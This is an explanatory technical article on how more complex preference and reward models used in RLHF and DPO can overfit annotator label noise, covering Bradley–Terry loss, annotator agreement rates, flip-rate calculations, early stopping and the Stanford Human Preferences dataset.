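# Why more complex preference models can fit label noise instead of preferences

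## What does a pairwise preference label record, and what counts as noise in it?

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers train AI assistants partly on these labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a preference model to many thousands of labels so that it predicts which of two responses people will prefer, then train the assistant to produce responses that the model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the labels, without a separate preference model.

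An assistant trained on preference labels inherits their faults. Annotators get tired, click the wrong button, disagree with one another and, fairly often, contradict their own earlier choices. A simple preference model can't reproduce most of these accidents, but a more complex one can reproduce many of them, and it may then predict new judgements no better than the simple model, or worse. How serious this is depends on how much of a typical label is accidental, and quite a lot of it is.

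### One comparison, from prompt to loss

In a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, someone asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running they are interested in. The other says "sure" and asks what kind of program they are looking for. The annotator chose the first, though the second has no obvious flaw. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of an ambiguous preference. The dataset keeps the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

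A pairwise label often records less than the annotator expressed. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about RLHF, Lambert describes rating scales with five or eight steps between "A is much better" and "B is much better", and notes that even the eight-step answers end up as a binary signal for training. Ties tend to be discarded. In MultiPref, a public dataset with four annotations per pair, about 26% of annotations are ties, and the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) excluded them from both training and evaluation.

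The standard way to learn from what remains is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), and assumes that

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A preference model built this way is a reward model. Wang and colleagues build theirs in the usual way, by adding one linear layer that outputs the score to a trained language model.

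Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the log loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and training lowers its average over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 costs 0.69, a margin of 3 costs 0.05, and a margin of −3, where the model confidently contradicts the label, costs 3.05.

Suppose many people judged one pair and a share p of them chose A. If the model gives A the probability q, its average log loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = p, so the loss favours uncertainty when people disagree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that, with unlimited data, minimising the loss brings the model's probabilities as close to the true ones as its form allows. Many datasets,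 however, hold only one label per pair, so the loss on each pair is not averaged over repeated judgments.

### Four ways a label can mislead

The most obvious kind of noise is an annotator's mistake. In one example from the same Anthropic data, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator, probably by accident, preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the data, and the models' average margin on this pair was −5.86, strongly against the label.

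*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an annotator is attentive with probability η and otherwise labels at random. Half of the random labels are correct by chance, so the flip rate, the probability that a label is the reverse of the intended one, is (1 − η)/2. An annotator who is inattentive on 20% of pairs therefore reverses 10% of labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, considers both this model and a second one, in which carelessness shrinks the score difference before it enters the logistic function. On obvious pairs, this annotator is never more than 90% correct under the first model, however bad the worse response is, whereas under the second, errors approach zero as the score difference grows. The test-study example looks more like the first model.

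An annotator can label a near tie either way without making a mistake. The preference probability for the two running-routine responses is presumably close to one half, so even a perfectly attentive annotator's choice is close to a coin toss. Such pairs are common. In three of the four datasets examined in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the preference was vague on most pairs, though some of the preference probabilities are themselves estimates from preference models. Collection practice also pushes some datasets towards ties. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, kept only the two best candidate reports for each query before asking experts to compare them, for the sensible reason that a model learns little from easily separated pairs.

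Labels can also differ because annotators want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. Three of them then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Different preferences about length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, contributed in 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because the three readers agreed only moderately about causes. Still, annotators who disagree because they prefer different lengths have not made a mistake, and each would probably make the same choice again a week later.

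Finally, a label may come from behaviour that measures something other than preference. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers its labels from the scores of Reddit comments, which depend on more than the comments' quality. Ordinary annotation has milder versions of this problem. Lambert mentions prefix bias, where the opening of a response influences the choice too much. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, even though each applies their own reading consistently.

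Label noise, in the strict sense, is the part of a label that would not recur if the same pair were judged again under the same conditions. Slips and near ties produce noise, but a steady bias towards long responses does not, because it would recur. Whether disagreement between annotators counts as noise depends on who judges the pair again. If the same person does, their firm preference produces the same label, but if a new annotator is drawn from the pool each time, the labels vary just as they would with noise. With only one label per pair, we need other evidence, such as repeated judgements from the same people, to distinguish a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from one on which people hold firm but opposing preferences.

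### What more labels would average out

When labeling errors are independent, taking the majority of several labels for the same pair removes many of them. If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, the majority of three labels is wrong 16% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 10% of the time.

Collecting a few more labels helps little when a pair is nearly tied. If 55% of judgements favour A, a single label favours B 45% of the time, and a majority of three favours B 43% of the time. Distinguishing 55% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 labels on that one pair, which is too expensive in practice. A few labels can at least reveal that judgements are split, which a single label cannot.

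When people disagree, more annotators give a more precise estimate of how the population divides, but that may not be the quantity we want. Suppose 60% of people favour A by a score difference of 2 and 40% favour B by a difference of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 53% of single comparisons, although B's average score is higher by 0.8. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many repeated comparisons within one person and task would close this gap. Assuming a known Bradley–Terry model for each person, they prove that the necessary number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average score between the models in the ranking. Averaging the standard estimates can need on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. Asking the same person a second question is therefore more useful than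 it may seem, but collectors seldom do it. For example, an early data release from the public comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Systematic errors do not average out, because more annotators of the same kind would repeat them. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency may not be what lowers the ratings, however, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

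### How often people agree

Asking the same person twice gives the cleanest measurement of noise, but few datasets allow it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons between responses to their own ChatGPT queries after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 68% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". The sample is small, and switching to the scale's middle option, "about the same", did not count as agreement.

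If a person judges the same pair twice, independently, and favours A with probability p each time, the two judgements agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs have the same preference strength, 68% agreement means the person makes their usual choice with probability 0.8, so one judgement in five goes against it. The agreement rate is lower than this probability because either judgement can go against the usual choice.

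The older figures for agreement between people come from the first large RLHF projects. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's training labellers. Newer measurements are in a similar range and vary mostly with the pairs being compared. For *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of its authors each labelled 204 comparisons, and a language-model judge rated its confidence on each. The two people agreed on 55% of the comparisons with the lowest confidence and 82% of those with the maximum confidence of 0.9. The formula also gives 82% for p = 0.9. *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement near 80% on 300 randomly chosen pairs.

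Some datasets report far higher agreement, usually as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The version used here counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed most, discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, and measured agreement on the rest. For the earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after better collection and a similar selection. With the discarded annotations put back, Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2, and 0.268 in MultiPref. Careful recruitment surely accounts for part of the 0.890, but that figure covers only annotations kept for their agreement, so the lower figures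 are a better guide to how annotators judge an unfiltered pair.

### The limit on measured accuracy

Noise in the test labels also hides how good a model is. Suppose a model picks the truly preferred response with probability a, and labels flip at rate r independently of the model's mistakes. The model matches the label when both are right, with probability a(1 − r), and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)r. So

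measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + a(1 − 2r).

With a = 0.9 and r = 0.25, this is 0.70, while a perfect model would score 0.75. Raising a from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 2.5 percentage points to the measured figure.

Using the formula to infer the flip rate from an agreement rate is risky, because the reward model's accuracy is also unknown. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored four open preference datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices. Agreement of 75% could mean a perfect reward model and a flip rate of 0.25, or a reward model that is right 81% of the time and a flip rate of 0.10.

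The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that label flips and model errors are independent. Suppose half of the pairs in a test set are clear (r = 0.05, a = 0.98) and half are close (r = 0.45, a = 0.6). The average flip rate is 0.25 and the average a is 0.79, for which the formula gives 0.645, but the measured accuracy is 0.72. A model that has learned the annotators' bias towards long responses will match their mistakes, which can raise its measured accuracy above 1 − r without making it better at judging quality.

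The human agreement rate is a lower bound on the best accuracy a model can achieve, though people often treat it as the upper bound. The best possible predictor picks the more popular side of every pair and matches a fresh label with probability m, the larger of p and 1 − p. Two annotators agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which never exceeds m. If the overall agreement rate is g, the best achievable accuracy lies between g (when every pair is either unanimous or a pure toss-up) and (1 + √(2g − 1))/2 (when all pairs are equally clear). For OpenAI's agreement rate of 72.6%, that range is 73% to 84%, so it is not suspicious for a reward model to beat the human agreement rate by a few points.

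Accuracy ceilings computed from small panels can be too high. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers vote on pairs of AI-generated graphics, gives two ceilings. The first, 0.741, is the average share of votes on the winning side. The second, 0.767, assumes a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs, which implies that about 47% of pairs split 3–2. If all five designers voted at random, both formulas would still give 0.69, even though no model could predict the votes better than chance. The true limit for this dataset is therefore probably lower than either figure.

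### What capacity means

Capacity is the range of preference patterns a model can fit, and it has several sources that are easy to confuse. The most familiar is backbone size, the number of parameters in the language model that reads the prompt and response. Another is the scoring head, which turns the backbone's output into a score. The head is usually a single linear layer, though a developer can use a deeper network, and it is the only part that training can change if the backbone is frozen. Training length also matters, because each further pass over the data can move the parameters closer to fitting individual labels. A large model whose training stops early may fit less label noise than a small one trained on every pair ten times.

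The remaining source is the form of the preference model. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. To fit this, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score A 0.85 above B, B 0.85 above C, and C 0.85 above A, which is impossible. Its best fit is 0.5 for all three pairs. A model that takes both responses as input together can fit the cycle, which is an advantage if the cycle is in people's preferences but not if it is only in the sample.

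One version of the reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses twelve features of a response pair, with one weight for each and an intercept. These thirteen parameters are too few to memorize the quirks of several hundred labels, but a language model with billions of parameters can do so. Requiring the model to give each response a single score does little to prevent this, because it only rules out patterns such as cycles, which need the same responses to recur in several pairs. When each response appears in just one pair, some set of scores reproduces every label in the dataset, including the flipped ones.

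## How does a flexible model turn an ambiguous label into a confident preference?

Suppose each response in a dataset appears in only one pair, and each pair has a single label and a true preference probability of 0.6. A reward model with enough capacity can fit every pair separately. Raising the probability of the recorded choice lowers the training loss whichever response the annotator chose, so training keeps raising it. Once the model gives every recorded choice a probability of 0.99, which takes a reward margin of 4.6, its training loss is about 0.01.

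If new people judge the same pairs, each new label matches the old one with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the model's accuracy on the new labels is 52%. Its average loss is 0.52 × 0.01 + 0.48 × 4.61, or about 2.2. A model that predicts the true probabilities gets 60% of the new labels right and has a loss of 0.673. Answering 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.693, less than a third of the loss of the model that fit its training labels almost perfectly.

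Most of the extra loss comes from overconfidence. The old label is only weak evidence about the new one. If the model gave the old label the 0.52 probability that this evidence supports, the loss would be 0.692, very slightly better than guessing.

One label per pair can't show that people disagree, and a few more labels don't reliably help. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a true preference of 0.8 can easily look like 1 in a small sample. At that preference, three labels for a pair all favour the usual winner 51% of the time, and when they do, the best-fitting score difference is infinite.

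*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the difference between A and B, but the single comparison makes the best-fitting difference between A and C infinite. C wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and the best fit then places C infinitely far above A. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons above 500, some problem of this kind gives the fitted model an arbitrarily large loss on fresh labels with probability at least 0.09.

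They blame the log loss, which seems a little unfair because, as they also note, the same loss recovers the true scores given a fixed set of responses and unlimited comparisons. The problem arises when a response appears too rarely, and in preference data for language models most responses appear only once or a few times.

Reward models can generalize to new pairs only because they share parameters between pairs. Because of this sharing, fitting an accidental label also shifts the scores of similar responses. The harm depends on how strong the preferences are and how many parameters must be estimated from the labels.

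### How many parameters can a weak preference support?

If people prefer one response with probability 0.5 + d, a model that predicts this probability has a log loss about 2d² nats lower per comparison than one that guesses 50/50. (A nat is the unit of log loss when using natural logarithms.) Because d is squared, learning a weak preference reduces the loss very little. The reduction is 0.131 nats at a probability of 0.75 and 0.005 at 0.55, so a preference one-fifth as strong gives about one twenty-sixth of the reduction.

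A model has to estimate that probability from the labels, and the estimate has a cost. Take a model with a single parameter, the share p of comparisons that the longer response wins. An estimate p̂ from n labels misses the true p by a random error with variance p(1 − p)/n. Predicting p̂ in place of p adds about

(p̂ − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

to the expected loss. Averaging over the random error cancels the p(1 − p) and leaves 1/(2n). If we instead sort the comparisons into k equal groups and estimate a separate share for each, every group has only n/k labels, and the cost rises to k/(2n).

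The same effect occurs in logistic models in general. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) states the classical theorem that, for a model with k parameters fitted to n labels, 2n times the excess loss of the best-fitting model approaches a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom as n grows. That distribution has mean k, so the excess loss averages about k/(2n). Each parameter also lowers the training loss by about 1/(2n), because the model fits random variation in the sample. The gap between the training loss and the loss on fresh labels is therefore about k/n.

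The gain 2d² equals the loss k/(2n) added by fitting k parameters when k = 4nd². With 10,000 comparisons, this break-even point is about 100 parameters if every preference probability is 0.55, and about 2,600 (using the exact gain) if every one is 0.75. With more parameters than that, a fully fitted model has a higher average loss on new labels than a constant answer of 0.5, even if it can represent the true probabilities exactly.

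Beating a constant answer is a weak test, and a developer usually wants to know whether one more parameter is worth adding. Suppose the parameter describes a feature that appears in m pairs, all of which would otherwise be close to even. Error in estimating it adds 1/(2m) to the expected loss on those pairs, so the parameter helps only if the feature moves the preference probability by more than 1/(2√m), which is one standard error of a share estimated from m labels. A feature present in all 10,000 pairs has to move the probability from 0.5 to 0.505. One that appears in 100 pairs has to move it to 0.55, and one that appears in four, to 0.75. Many of the differences between responses are rare in this sense, like a particular joke or an unusual way of laying out a recipe. A model that estimates thousands of such effects, most of them close to zero, adds estimation error with each one.

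Using a simpler model doesn't protect against systematic biases. If the longer response wins 60% of 10,000 comparisons, adding a single parameter for length helps about 400 times as much as it hurts, so even a very simple model will learn to prefer longer responses.

Preference data may not meet the assumptions behind the calculation. It treats the labels as independent, but one annotator may label hundreds of pairs, and their habits affect all of them. It also assumes that the model's form can represent the true probabilities. When it can't, the excess loss follows a different distribution, as Chardon and colleagues note. Finally, n has to be large compared with k. A model with 2,600 parameters and 10,000 comparisons hardly meets that condition, so the break-even point for strong preferences is probably lower than the formula suggests.

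Even an ordinary scoring head can be large by this standard. In Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model from Meta, the final layer outputs 4,096 numbers. With the backbone frozen, fitting a linear scoring head is logistic regression with 4,096 parameters on the difference between the two responses' outputs. After 100,000 comparisons, the estimated excess loss is 0.0205 nats, slightly more than the total gain available from preferences of 0.6. The actual excess loss is usually lower because developers seldom train the head to the minimum, and short training barely changes the weights on features that vary little.

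### What label flips do to the signal

A flip rate r weakens the preference that the labels show. A label favours A if the annotator meant A and no flip occurred, or if they meant B and the label flipped. The total probability is

(0.5 + d)(1 − r) + (0.5 − d)r = 0.5 + (1 − 2r)d.

Flips therefore shrink d by the factor 1 − 2r, and the available gain by roughly (1 − 2r)². A flip rate of 0.10 removes 36% of the information and a flip rate of 0.25 removes 75%, so 10,000 labels with a quarter of them reversed are worth about 2,500 clean ones. The break-even numbers of parameters for 10,000 comparisons fall accordingly:

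| True preference probability | No flips | Flip rate 0.10 | Flip rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 64 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 260 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 2,600 | 1,650 | 630 |

In this calculation, a near tie and a careless annotator do the same kind of damage. So does disagreement between annotators who each have a firm preference, when the model doesn't know who gave which label.

More data can overcome even a high flip rate when the underlying pattern is clear. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse a family of training methods that includes DPO, with training stopped after a limited number of steps. Assuming that the model's internal features form two clusters, one for each correct answer, they prove that the error rate on new examples stays close to zero as long as the flip rate r is below one half by a margin of order √(log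 N / N), where N is the number of training examples. Equivalently, N(1 − 2r)² must exceed some multiple of log N, where (1 − 2r)² is the same squared shrinkage as before.

The result depends on how well the clusters separate. Im and Li checked their assumptions on datasets from Anthropic in which a model agrees or disagrees with statements that express a particular trait. Within a cluster the features were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the cluster's mean. Judgements about which of two decent answers is better are unlikely to separate so neatly.

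### Which pairs drive training?

The break-even calculation describes a model at the minimum of its training loss. The gradient shows how the model gets there and what it learns on the way. For a pair with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). Each pair's effect on the parameters is therefore weighted by one minus the probability the model gives to its label. At the start of training, the margins are near zero, so every pair has a weight of about 0.5.

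Suppose annotators agree completely on a set of clear pairs, but 10% of the labels are flipped. After some training, the model scores the better response in each pair 3 points higher. A correctly labelled pair now has a weight of 0.047 and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.953, about twenty times as much. The flipped pairs are a tenth of the data but carry 69% of the total weight.

Flipped labels do no harm if the model can't distinguish the flipped pairs from the others. If 90% of the labels favour the better response, the opposing pulls from the correct and flipped labels cancel when the model gives that response a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. At a difference of 3, the model is overconfident, and the flipped pairs pull the difference back down.

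A more flexible model can also reduce the loss by using peculiarities of each pair, such as a rare word or an odd line break, to raise the margin on a flipped pair while hardly changing its predictions elsewhere. The gradients from correct and flipped labels then act on different combinations of parameters and no longer cancel, so training can continue until the model is confident about both kinds of label. A less flexible model trained on the same labels with the same log loss would instead predict a moderate probability where the labels disagree.

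Ambiguous pairs have a similar effect even when nobody makes a mistake. If the model correctly gives the more popular response a probability of 0.6, labels that agree have a weight of 0.4 and those that disagree have 0.6, for an average of 0.48. That is about ten times the weight of a clear, correctly labelled pair with a margin of 3. Late in training, near ties can therefore provide most of the gradient, although they are the least informative pairs. In simulations for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the trained model made worse choices when a larger share of pairs had preference probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

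Image-classification researchers described this sequence well before most work on reward models for chatbots. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly flipping 40% of the labels. The network first learned to predict the true classes, even for many of the mislabelled photographs, and later memorised the wrong labels.

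The same thing happens in much simpler models. Liu and colleagues proved it for a linear classifier with two clusters of examples and nearly as many features as examples. At first all the examples influence training about equally, so the correctly labelled majority sets its direction. As the classifier fits that majority, the influence of the correct examples shrinks and that of the mislabelled ones grows. With so many features, the classifier has enough directions unrelated to the true pattern to fit every wrong label.

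Models don't always fit clean labels before noisy ones. In the 2026 experiments on modular arithmetic in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, where every update used the whole dataset, small networks fitted the noisy labels slightly faster than the clean ones at the start of training. A similar pattern appeared on handwritten digits. The likely reason is that each noisy example can contribute a larger gradient. Developers normally train reward models on small batches, so it's unclear how far this finding carries over.

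Early learning is also less helpful for preference data than for photographs. A mislabelled photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and the network can learn to recognise it before it memorises the wrong label. A pair with a preference probability of 0.6 has no correct label to recover, so the best the model can do is reach 0.6 and stay there. From that point, it can memorise the recorded choice without having to reverse a confident prediction.

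### When the margins have no limit

If some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair as its label does, the data are separable. Doubling all the scores from that setting always lowers the log loss, so the loss has no minimum at finite scores.

*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes a result that Thomas Cover published in the 1960s. When labels are fair coin flips and the dataset is large, a linear model can almost certainly separate them once it has more than half as many parameters as there are examples. A scoring head with 4,096 weights could therefore fit about 8,000 random preference labels without error, provided the features are sufficiently varied.

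For normally distributed features, Candès and Sur derive the threshold when the labels do depend on the features. A stronger signal lowers it, because the true pattern already predicts many of the labels correctly and leaves fewer exceptions for the spare parameters to fit. Chardon and colleagues explain that even before this threshold, when the data are nearly separable, the best-fitting model gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

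Margins grow towards infinity slowly during training. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that for linear models they grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. For the pairs with the smallest margins, reaching a probability of 0.999 takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 0.99. Over those steps, the model's weights slowly turn towards the direction that separates the labels by the widest margin. Soudry and colleagues point out that this can improve a classifier's accuracy even while its validation loss rises. The rising loss reflects growing overconfidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

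Large reward models can overfit much sooner. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, reported that a reward model's test loss can start to rise after a single pass over the data. During that first pass, the model has not seen any of the pairs before, so the loss measured just before each update is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen pairs. On the second pass, the model has already seen the labels, and a falling training loss may reflect memorisation. Developers often stop after one pass for this reason, though stopping does more harm when the model still had a lot to learn.

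### Why noise favours simpler models

If each label is flipped at random with probability r, the flips shrink every model's measured advantage over chance by the same factor, 1 − 2r, whether the model is simple or complex. With unlimited data, they would therefore never change which model is best.

The difference appears with limited data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, prove that randomly flipping labels increases the variance of the error. For example, if a model has an error rate of 10%, flipping 25% of the labels raises that rate to 30% and the variance per example from 0.09 to 0.21. Their upper bound on the gap between training error and true error contains a term that grows with the square root of the variance, and in this example that term increases by about half. With more noise, a model's training error can fall further below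 its true error by chance, and a class with many possible models is more likely to contain one for which this happens.

An upper bound can rise without the actual gap rising, so the experiments matter. Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real datasets and trained decision trees, which classify examples through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. For trees of a fixed depth, the gap between training and held-out error grew with the noise. When they chose the depth by cross-validation, the best trees were shallower with more noise. The best number of trees in a boosted ensemble, which combines many small trees, also fell.

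In another experiment, more trees tended to come close to the best training error as noise increased. Noise makes many different models hard to tell apart, and a simple one is more likely to be among them.

These results are for tabular data and count errors without regard to confidence. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that much of their argument relies on experiments, and that they don't know how it extends to losses that depend on an example's distance from the decision boundary, such as log loss. A single confident mistake can add as much log loss as dozens of slightly uncertain correct predictions, so noise is probably an even stronger reason to restrain the model when its predicted probabilities matter.

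Simplicity is also harder to define for a reward model than for a tree. A large pretrained backbone may represent helpfulness in a few strong features that a small one lacks, and could then learn the preference with less change to its parameters.

### Where the classical argument stops

The formula k/(2n) describes the best fit when there are many more examples than parameters. It doesn't apply to a reward model with 8 billion parameters, all trained on 10,000 comparisons. It would predict an added loss of 400,000 nats, but models of this size predict new preference labels well above chance. When there are more parameters than examples, many different parameter settings can reproduce all the labels, and how well the model predicts new labels depends on which of these settings training reaches.

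As a model's capacity increases, its error on new examples sometimes falls, rises to a peak, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes near the point where the model has just enough capacity to fit every label. At that point very few solutions fit all the labels, and fitting the noisy ones may require large, erratic weights. With many more parameters, training can find a solution that fits the same labels with smaller weights and disturbs other predictions less. Label noise tends to make the peak higher, while stopping training early or penalising large weights can flatten it. The second fall doesn't always take the error below its first minimum, so double descent alone is not a reason to choose the largest model available.

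In the most favourable case, called benign overfitting, a model fits all the noisy labels and still predicts new examples almost as well as possible. Theorists understand this best for linear regression, where, roughly, a few features must vary a great deal and carry the signal, while a very large number of others each vary only a little. Training can then fit each noisy label through a combination of minor features that new examples are unlikely to share.

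Fitting noise does more harm in logistic models, which are closer to reward models. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study data with at least as many features as examples, where the labels follow a logistic model with a constant amount of noise. They prove that if training stops at the right time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If training continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new labels grows without limit and the error in the predicted probabilities never falls to zero.

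Overconfidence may not reduce accuracy. Suppose annotators choose the more popular response in every pair with probability 0.6, and a model always favours that response but gives it a probability of 0.99. The model's accuracy on new labels is 0.60, the best possible, but its loss is 1.85. A developer who checked only held-out accuracy would miss the problem.

But accuracy can also suffer. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues prove that every model that fits all the labels falls short of the best accuracy by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log n), where n is the number of examples. Halving that lower bound requires raising the number of examples to its fourth power, for instance from 10,000 to 10¹⁶. A model that stops training early needs far fewer examples. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which a developer doesn't know, but a validation set can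 help to find a good time in practice. Wu and colleagues stress that these results don't contradict the examples of benign overfitting, which rest on different assumptions about the data.

A large enough dataset may prevent these problems. In one experiment from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend from noise-free data persisted across the model sizes tested. The theory predicts this trend only with more than 300,000 comparisons. If the flips were spread evenly, the noisy labels would contain about as much information as 32,000 clean ones, still a fairly large dataset.

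Memorisation is less likely to be harmless when preferences are weak. At the opposite extreme from benign overfitting, a model judges each new pair by copying the label of the most similar training pair. If both pairs have a preference probability of 0.5 + d, the copied label matches the new pair's label with probability 0.5 + 2d², while the best predictor is right with probability 0.5 + d. Copying therefore keeps only a fraction 2d of the best predictor's advantage over chance. At a preference probability of 0.95, it keeps 90% of that advantage, with an accuracy of 0.905 compared with the best predictor's 0.95. At 0.6 it keeps 20%, and at 0.55 it keeps 10%, with an accuracy of 0.505.

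Real reward models lie between these extremes, and where they fall probably depends on how closely new responses resemble the training data. Assistants often repeat phrases and layouts, so the features a model uses to memorise one label may well appear in other responses. This might lower accuracy by a few points on clear preferences, but on near ties it could remove most of what the model has learned.

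## What happens on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset?

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is a good place to look for noise fitting because its labels are plentiful but weak. It has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic-specific forums, where people ask for help with things like baking, engineering and sick pets. The preference labels are inferred from votes that Reddit users had already cast, and no annotator compared the two comments in a pair.

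### How a Reddit thread becomes a label

A comment's Reddit score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. An older comment can score higher than a better one because it has had longer to collect votes. The dataset therefore includes only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. A head start can't explain that higher score, so the later comment counts as preferred.

This rule improves the labels but can't remove the effect of luck. Suppose the later comment is better in half of all pairs, and that it outscores the earlier comment 60% of the time when it is better and 20% of the time when it is worse. Labelling the higher-scoring comment as better in every pair would be correct 70% of the time. Keeping only the pairs where the later comment has the higher score would raise this to 75%, but it would discard 60% of the pairs and still leave a quarter of the remaining labels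 wrong.

The rule also has the side effect that the preferred comment is always the later one. Some comments reveal that they came late, for example by expressing surprise that nobody has mentioned something yet. A model that picks up on such phrases will match more labels, in the test data as well as the training data, without judging helpfulness. It's unclear how much of the accuracy on SHP comes from this.

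The comments in a pair may have different purposes. In one example from the cooking forum, someone wants to take ten pounds of raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds, and has been using tweezers. One commenter suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. The other says that raspberry stains fade within weeks and hopes somebody gets nice photos of her dress first. A reader could reasonably upvote the first comment for being useful and the second for being funny.

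### Why the votes are weak evidence

Many labels may rest on few votes. A comment needs a Reddit score of 2 to enter the dataset, so a pair with scores of 4 and 2 qualifies. Its score ratio, the preferred comment's score divided by the other's, is 2. Each comment starts with a score of 1, so if all the votes were upvotes, one comment got three votes and the other got one. Four voters with no preference would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time. A pair with scores of 200 and 100 has the same ratio, but voters with no preference, acting independently, would almost never split that unevenly.

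However, voters don't act independently. Reddit scores are public, and Stanford warns that a high score attracts more upvotes. In an extreme case, two equally good comments are posted at the same moment, each with a starting score of 1, and every new voter upvotes one of them with probability proportional to its current score. In this classic urn problem, the first comment's long-run share of the total score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Even after many votes, one comment has at least twice the other's score about two-thirds of the time. Real voters care about merit, so the effect must be smaller on Reddit, but a large score ratio still doesn't guarantee a strong preference.

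If a comment wins only because voters happened to follow early votes, the label is noise in the strict sense, because the other comment might win if the thread ran again. A joke that wins for its humour, by contrast, would probably win again, so the label fairly reliably records something other than helpfulness. Vote totals also hide disagreement, since they don't show whether most voters mildly liked a comment or a firm minority disliked it.

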